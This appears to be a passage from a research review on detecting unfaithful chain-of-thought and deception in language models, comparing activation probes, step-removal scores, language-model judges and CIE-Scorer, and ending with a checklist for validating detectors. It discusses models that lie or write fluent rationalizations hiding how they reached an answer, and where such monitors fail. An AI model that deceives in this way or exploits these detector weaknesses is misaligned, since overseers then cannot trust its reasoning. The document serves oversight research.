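This recipe is almost the reverse of the answer-first one. In the deception set, the text is identical in both classes and the instruction stays in the prompt, so the probe has to learn how the instruction changes the model's internal state. The answer-first set deletes the instruction, which leaves the probe only the text to learn from. This difference fits the idea that answer-first probes may miss organic rationalization partly because the instruction was deleted.

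Later studies have been less encouraging. Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe in Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets and got an average AUROC of 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a game whose prompt openly tells the model to lie, but only 0.374 on one that pressures the model to contradict facts it can otherwise state correctly. They also trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Angdembay and colleagues used only one pair of instructions for their answer-first set, so a different pair might transfer better or worse.

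von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for shortcuts that such probes might have learned. They had Llama 3.3 70B play characters such as a flat-earther and compared the resulting falsehoods with its ordinary true answers. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.862. But the characters' prompts appeared only with the false answers, and when the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the score fell to 0.438. In another test, the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. There the probe scored 0.170, which suggests that it had partly learned to detect disobedience.

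They also showed that better synthetic data can help. Their own probe, whose training examples included instructions to give wrong answers, scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same character prompt. This is a useful precedent for answer-first traces, where the instruction is also correlated with the label.

The closest parallel is *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), which compares instructed deception with deception that Llama-3.1-70B produced when a scenario gave it an incentive to deceive but no instruction to. Probes trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on spontaneous deception, and probes trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, whereas the directions for answer-first and human-labelled traces had a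 cosine of −0.32.

The instructed probes did best when Luikham trained them on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and applied them to the response. This again suggests that the state an instruction produces is more useful for training probes than the text that follows it. But the instructed probes transferred less well when they had to identify the type of spontaneous deception, recognising only 16.4% of fabrications and 39.3% of omissions. The study tested one model, and another language model wrote the scenarios.

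Deception is probably easier to detect than rationalization. In Luikham's scenarios, the prompt states the true fact, so a judge can compare the response with it, whereas a rationalization of a right answer may contain no false statement. The signal also seems much stronger for deception. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes directly on their deception datasets, nine out of ten scored at least 0.993. Angdembay and colleagues' probes reached only about 0.7, even when they trained them on the human faithfulness labels.

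### Probes for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a model's response could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, most of which consist of real text.

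That score is less impressive in practice than it sounds. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. If 100 conversations in 10,000 were high-stakes, it would catch 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms. The probe also reacted to particular words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

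High stakes are easier to detect than rationalization because they are visible in the text, whereas no reader can label a fluent rationalization with the same confidence. GPT-4o could label the conversations just by reading them, and people largely agreed with its labels. But because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and the researchers then discarded the ambiguous cases, a probe could do well partly by learning how GPT-4o labels high stakes.

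Two of the findings suggest changes to try with answer-first probes. Probes that read only the last token consistently did poorly, as the best ones combined information from the whole conversation, and Angdembay and colleagues' probes read only the last token. The researchers also improved their probes by adding just 32 labelled examples from the target setting, half of them high-stakes. Doing the same for rationalizations of right answers would use 16 of Llama's 26 unfaithful traces and leave only ten for testing.

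## What goes wrong when synthetic labels stand in for real ones

An answer-first label records that someone gave the model an answer, and a hint-flip label records that the model changed its answer after a hint. Both are proxy labels, meaning they record how a researcher made or scored a trace and are used as a substitute for knowing whether it is unfaithful. People use proxy labels to train detectors, choose between them, and estimate how well they will work.

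Flawed labels do less harm in training than in the other uses, because a detector can still learn something useful from them. Many of Llama's hint-flips were probably accidents, yet the probes trained on them transferred to some human-labelled traces. If the training fails, a test on real cases will show it, and the researcher will mainly have lost time.

Using synthetic labels to choose between detectors is riskier, because the labels have to rank the detectors in the same order as real cases would. Llama's answer-first and hint-flip probes had nearly the same AUROC, 0.739 and 0.752, on held-out traces of the kind each was trained on. Only the test on human-labelled mistakes separated them. Angdembay and colleagues conclude that the cleanest and most controllable way of making unfaithful traces gave the least valid proxy.

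Estimating a detector's performance is the most demanding use of synthetic labels, because the score itself has to hold for real cases. An overseer who believes an inflated estimate may stop checking traces in other ways.

### What a drop in AUROC means in practice

A worked example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve for faithful traces and another, equally wide, for unfaithful ones. Suppose also that the overseer sets the cut-off so that 5% of faithful traces cause false alarms. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of unfaithful traces that the detector catches is

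$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})-1.645\big).$$

Qwen-2.5-7B's answer-first probes had a nested AUROC of 0.772 on answer-first traces, which implies that they would catch about 28% of those traces. On Qwen's human-labelled correct-answer cases, the closest available match to organic rationalizations, the AUROC was 0.517, which implies that they would catch about 6%.

Of those correct-answer cases, 48 out of 200 were unfaithful, or 24%. The table applies that rate to 10,000 traces.

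| | Expected from answer-first traces | Expected from human-labelled traces |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful traces caught, out of 2,400 | 666 | 136 |
| False alarms, out of 7,600 | 380 | 380 |
| Share of flagged traces that are unfaithful | 64% | 26% |

An overseer who expected about two-thirds of the flags to be correct would find that about a quarter were. Flagging traces at random would be correct almost as often, 24% of the time.

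The comparison is only illustrative, because 0.772 comes from a layer chosen on the training traces, while 0.517 is an average over all layers. A well-chosen layer might do better than the average.

The example favors the detector by assuming that the false-alarm rate stays at 5% on new traces. A cut-off chosen on synthetic traces may not keep it there. If organic traces of both kinds score half a standard deviation higher than synthetic ones, perhaps because they cover different subjects, the false-alarm rate rises to about 13%. This rise wouldn't show in the AUROC, because the shift doesn't change how the organic traces rank against one another.

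### The step-removal score

A developer without human labels might instead test a detector against an automated measure of faithfulness. FaithCoT-Bench includes one, which Angdembay and colleagues examined closely. This step-removal score deletes each step of a trace in turn and measures how far the probability of the final answer moves. For a trace $C$ with steps $s_1,\dots,s_T$ and final answer $a$, it is

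$$S(C)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|P(a\mid C)-P(a\mid C\setminus s_i)\big|.$$

If deleting the steps changes little, the answer apparently didn't depend on them, so a low score is supposed to indicate an unfaithful trace.

On 633 human-labelled traces from Llama and Qwen, the score does the opposite. Used as intended, it has an AUROC of 0.349, with a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.389. So it tends to rate unfaithful traces as the more faithful ones. These are the average scores:

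| Final answer | Faithful traces | Unfaithful traces |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.230 | 0.405 |
| Wrong | 0.371 | 0.397 |

The reversal is concentrated among right answers, where the AUROC is 0.333. Among wrong answers it is 0.470, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

According to Angdembay and colleagues, this happens because a model that can solve a problem can also repair a damaged solution. Suppose we delete the step in the cinema problem that adds $360 and $150. A capable model can redo the addition, so the probability of 400 might fall only from 0.95 to 0.92. If the other steps are as easy to replace, the score is about 0.03, and the honest solution looks unfaithful. Now suppose a model can't solve the problem itself and relies on a written argument for 400. Deleting a step might lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.50. The score would then be near 0.40, and the rationalization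 would look faithful.

The part about honest solutions is convincing, but the part about rationalizations is less so. If a model had firmly settled on an answer before reasoning, deleting its reasoning shouldn't matter much either. The high scores of the unfaithful traces suggest that the model was often unsure of its answer and needed the reasoning to support it, so perhaps few of these traces are rationalizations of a firmly held answer. One could check this by having the model answer each question without reasoning, then comparing the scores of traces where it was equally confident.

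The score also performs below chance on multiple-choice algebra problems from the hint-flip set, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. With the answer-key hint, they were 0.390 and 0.270. No annotator judged these traces, so the benchmark's experts can't be the only cause of the reversal. But Angdembay and colleagues point out that the reversal was to be expected here, because the genuine traces come from problems the model had solved, where it can easily repair a deletion, and the hint-flip traces come from problems it had failed. They regard the result as support for their explanation, not as fully independent evidence that the score is inversely related to faithfulness.

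The benchmark's public code lacks the module that computes the score, so Angdembay and colleagues used the stored values for the benchmark's traces. Scores from their own version of the module had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the stored values on 30 traces.

A related measure, which tracks how much the answer probabilities change as each step is added, also has an AUROC below 0.5 when used as intended (0.374). Angdembay and colleagues add that Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva found below-chance AUROCs for similar measures in a 2026 evaluation with constructed ground truth.

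Reversing the step-removal score gives an AUROC of 0.651, still below the 0.696 from flagging every wrong answer. The reversed score would also penalize honest solutions to hard problems, because their steps are necessary.

Developers can mistake a high correlation with a synthetic label for evidence that a detector works. Angdembay and colleagues report a signal that had a correlation of 0.87 with the step-removal score but did no better than guessing against the human labels. A developer who had only the score would probably have taken 0.87 as excellent validation. Since the score is itself an attempt at a detector, the correlation showed only that the two gave similar results.

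The human labels are proxies too, based on visible signs that Shen and colleagues call "practical substitutes" for the model's actual reasoning, so the experts may sometimes be wrong. But with an AUROC of 0.349, the score disagrees with the experts too much to replace their labels.

### A language model as judge

Asking another language model to judge the trace avoids synthetic training data. Angdembay and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score all 1,303 labelled traces from 0 to 100, using a single prompt that they wrote in advance and didn't tune.

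The judge's AUROC was 0.782 overall, 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. This was better than any automated measure tested, and better than flagging every wrong answer, which scored 0.703 on the same traces. The judge is clearly detecting more than mistakes, but its scores partly track them. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.684, even though it wasn't given information about which answers were right.

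Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a detector with these AUROCs and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 38% of the unfaithful traces with right answers and 16% of those with wrong ones. In practice, the overseer couldn't set that rate so precisely, because 98% of the judge's responses were one of seven scores (0, 10, 20, 30, 70, 80 and 100). Moving the cut-off past one of these scores can change the verdict on a large group of traces.

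GPT-4o-mini's judgement becomes the new proxy, and the evidence for it is its agreement with two human experts. The judge's prompt mentions rationalization of a predetermined answer and steps that don't support the conclusion, which closely match the experts' two main categories. The judge and the experts may therefore agree because they look for the same visible flaws. Both would probably miss the rationalized egg problem, which has no such flaw. If they did, the judge's verdict of "faithful" would count as correct, and its AUROC would not fall.

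A probe might help with such cases because it doesn't depend only on what a reader can see. Averaging its scores with the judge's raised the AUROC on Llama's wrong answers to 0.699, but when Angdembay and colleagues used logistic regression to learn the weights, the combination reached only 0.666. On the 48 traces in the middle third of the judge's scores, where a second opinion would be most useful, the probe's AUROC was 0.536. That group is too small to be conclusive, but it gives little reason to think that the probe resolves the judge's uncertain cases.

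The probe in this combination also learned from human labels, so the result doesn't show that adding an answer-first probe would help. On these same traces, the answer-first probes did slightly worse than guessing.

Better prompts may produce better judges. In FaithCoT-Bench, a judge that assessed the whole trace usually beat one that looked for errors in individual steps. Shen and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful) and recall $R$ (the share of unfaithful traces that get flagged):

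$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Faithful-Judge, the whole-trace judge, had F1 scores of 65% to 79% on traces from Llama and Qwen, but mostly between 42% and 55% on traces from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Shen and colleagues think that stronger models write more deceptively plausible reasoning. Some of the drop may instead be because fewer of those traces were unfaithful, which tends to lower F1. Random guessing also generally scored lower on those two models. In Angdembay and colleagues' test, the AUROC on wrong answers was no lower for the two closed models than for the open ones.

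### CIE-Scorer

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes CIE-Scorer, a detector that learns from human labels and compares a model's written reasoning with an approximation of the internal computation behind it. Some of the same researchers worked on FaithCoT-Bench.

For each sentence, CIE-Scorer first picks out a few informative tokens, where the model was uncertain and a different token would change the rest of the sentence or the model's later predictions. It then applies *circuit tracing*, which breaks the model's activations into simpler features and estimates how much each feature contributed to the next. This produces a small network of contributions, called a circuit, for each sentence.

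A neural network compresses the circuit for each sentence into a list of numbers, which represents the model's computation for that sentence. A second list, the average of the sentence's activations at layer 15, represents its text. CIE-Scorer builds a graph from each set of lists, linking consecutive sentences and sentences with similar representations. The distance $s$ between the two graphs is the unfaithfulness score.

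Training uses the human label $y$, which is 1 for an unfaithful trace and 0 for a faithful one. For each trace, the quantity to minimize is

$$(1-y)\,s+y\max(0,\,m-s).$$

This pulls the graphs of faithful traces together and pushes those of unfaithful traces at least a distance $m$ apart.

Training adjusts the representations until the distance matches the experts' labels, so a large distance is not direct evidence that the text and the computation disagree. Shen and colleagues report that faithful traces have the smallest distances in all four subjects, which is what the training is designed to produce. Although the detector's inputs come from inside the model, it still relies on the experts' judgement as a proxy for faithfulness.

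FaithCoT-Bench describes a plan to use tools like circuit analysis to investigate whether the visible signs experts relied on match the model's real decision process. CIE-Scorer can't test this, because it learns from labels based on those same signs.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, the only model tested, together with F1 scores for the two FaithCoT-Bench judges. Step-Judge is the one that looks for errors in individual steps.

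| Questions | CIE-Scorer accuracy | CIE-Scorer F1 | Step-Judge F1 | Faithful-Judge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 69.0% | 60.8% | 59.4% | 77.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0% | 71.5% | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| AQuA | 77.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biomedical) | 78.0% | 79.7% | 69.2% | 79.2% |

Shen and colleagues claim the best results on all four datasets, but their comparison leaves out Faithful-Judge, which did much better than CIE-Scorer on logic questions and slightly better on average (73.6% against 71.2%). The only judge they include, which they call BiGGen, has exactly the same F1 scores as Step-Judge. The comparison between CIE-Scorer and the judges is imperfect because only CIE-Scorer needs some of the labelled traces for training, so the test traces may differ. The test sets must also be small, since Llama has only about 300 labelled traces across the four subjects.

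They also don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Across all the Llama and Qwen traces, flagging every wrong answer would give an accuracy of 69% and an F1 of 60%, almost the same as CIE-Scorer's results on LogiQA. The comparison is rough because it pools two models and four subjects, but a good part of CIE-Scorer's success might come from recognizing mistakes. The paper also has some smaller errors. It claims a gain of 5.4 percentage points in accuracy on AQuA where its own results give 3.3, and one table swaps the scores for AQuA and the biomedical questions.

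Shen and colleagues also tested transfer between subjects. A detector trained on the biomedical questions did as well on LogiQA as one trained on LogiQA. But most transfers to or from algebra kept less than half of the F1 score. For a detector tested on algebra, that means an F1 below about 36%, roughly what random guessing achieves. If human labels from mathematics don't carry over to other subjects, answer-first traces from mathematics probably won't either.

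In CIE-Scorer, the text of post-hoc reasoning tended to differ from the model's circuits in the content of sentences, while the text of spurious chains tended to differ in the links between sentences. A developer could use this distinction to check whether synthetic traces resemble organic rationalizations. Answer-first traces, for instance, would be a poor substitute if they showed the pattern of spurious chains.

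### Mixing natural and synthetic failures

Another option is to combine many kinds of examples, so that a detector can't rely on features specific to one method of making them. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, did this for driving models. These models take a camera image and write a scene description, a justification and a decision, such as "yield", before they output a planned path.

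Their dataset has 40,000 records, with 10,000 from each of four sources:

- reasoning that Google's Gemini wrote for recorded drives;
- reasoning and paths from the driving model itself, with whatever errors it happened to make;
- records in which the researchers replaced one part, such as the justification, with the same part from another drive;
- records in which Gemini deliberately introduced one plausible inconsistency.

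The researchers had Gemini read every record and judge five links separately, such as whether the decision follows from the justification and whether the path carries out the decision. This improves on answer-first labels because a record's source doesn't determine its label. A swap that happens to leave a record consistent doesn't automatically produce a negative example, nor is a natural record with an error automatically counted as positive.

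It also makes Gemini's judgement the proxy, so Foutter and colleagues checked it against labels from four people on 100 traces. Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of the traces, depending on the link. Its agreement with individual annotators was within the range of their agreement with each other, except on the link between the scene and the justification.

In the printed prompts, Gemini breaks that link by rewriting the scene description so that it no longer supports the justification. But when labelling the link, Gemini is instructed to ignore the scene description and compare the justification with the unchanged camera image. It could therefore label a deliberately broken link "consistent", though it should still catch the false scene description under a separate heading.

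Foutter and colleagues trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, on these labels. It reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on 250 held-out annotations. They used it as a reward when training a driving model. On drives in Germany, Gemini judged 61.4% of the driving model's outputs fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. Because Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final result, a mistake it makes consistently could raise the reported score without improving the reasoning. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that Pinocchio inherits Gemini's errors.

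Even perfect consistency labels would miss some rationalizations because, as Foutter and colleagues say, a model can write a fully consistent trace while choosing its action in some other way. For example, a driving model might brake because it has learned to brake at a certain kind of junction, and then correctly mention a pedestrian. All five links would hold even though the model didn't brake because of the pedestrian.

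Testing on a mixed dataset can also hide weak performance on the natural cases. If a detector were right about 97% of altered records and 77% of natural ones, it would score 87% on an evenly mixed test, but an overseer would care about its accuracy on the natural records.

### Checking a detector before relying on it

Angdembay and colleagues recommend checking labels against the raw data, reporting simple baselines, and testing synthetic traces against human-labelled ones before using them as substitutes. The following procedure is based on their advice and the problems above. The checks that take less work come first, and failing any of them can make the later results meaningless.

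1. Verify what the labels mean in the data. Compare each label with other stored fields, such as the final answer, since FaithCoT-Bench's documentation had swapped its codes for right and wrong answers. Record the version of the dataset, because labels can change between releases. For synthetic traces, read a sample and check that the recipe had its intended effect, for example by asking hint-flip questions again without the hint.

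2. Run text and question-only baselines, including very crude ones. Angdembay and colleagues tested a measure that counts the steps that don't follow from the question and earlier steps. On right answers it had an AUROC of 0.622, which looked like a modest success. But simply counting all the steps gave 0.620, and the *share* of unsupported steps gave 0.528. The measure was mostly detecting long traces.

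3. Test on organic cases, or on human-labelled ones if nothing better exists. Fix the layer and every other setting beforehand, and report the number of unfaithful traces and the uncertainty along with the score. Mohammad and colleagues propose a useful addition, which is to edit traces and see whether the verdict responds properly. It should stay the same after an edit that leaves faithfulness unchanged, and move in the right direction after one that changes it. They combine the two results with a harmonic mean, so a detector can't do well by never changing its verdict. Independent auditors have to confirm the edits that change faithfulness, which may be hard for fluent rationalizations.

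4. Report right and wrong answers separately, and split the results by model and subject where there are enough traces. Pooling can inflate a score even after the split by correctness. The judge's 0.679 on wrong answers is higher than its score for any of the four models taken alone, which ranged from 0.599 to 0.657. If one model is unfaithful more often than another, a judge can gain by giving all of its traces higher scores, without getting any better at telling them apart.

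5. Set the cut-off on organic data, using different traces from those in the final test. CIE-Scorer's cut-off comes from a separate set of human-labelled traces, which is the right approach, but there are very few traces to spare. Qwen has 152 faithful traces with right answers, so a 5% false-alarm rate depends on the seven or eight with the highest scores. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 9%, even if the overseer used all 152 and left none for the test.
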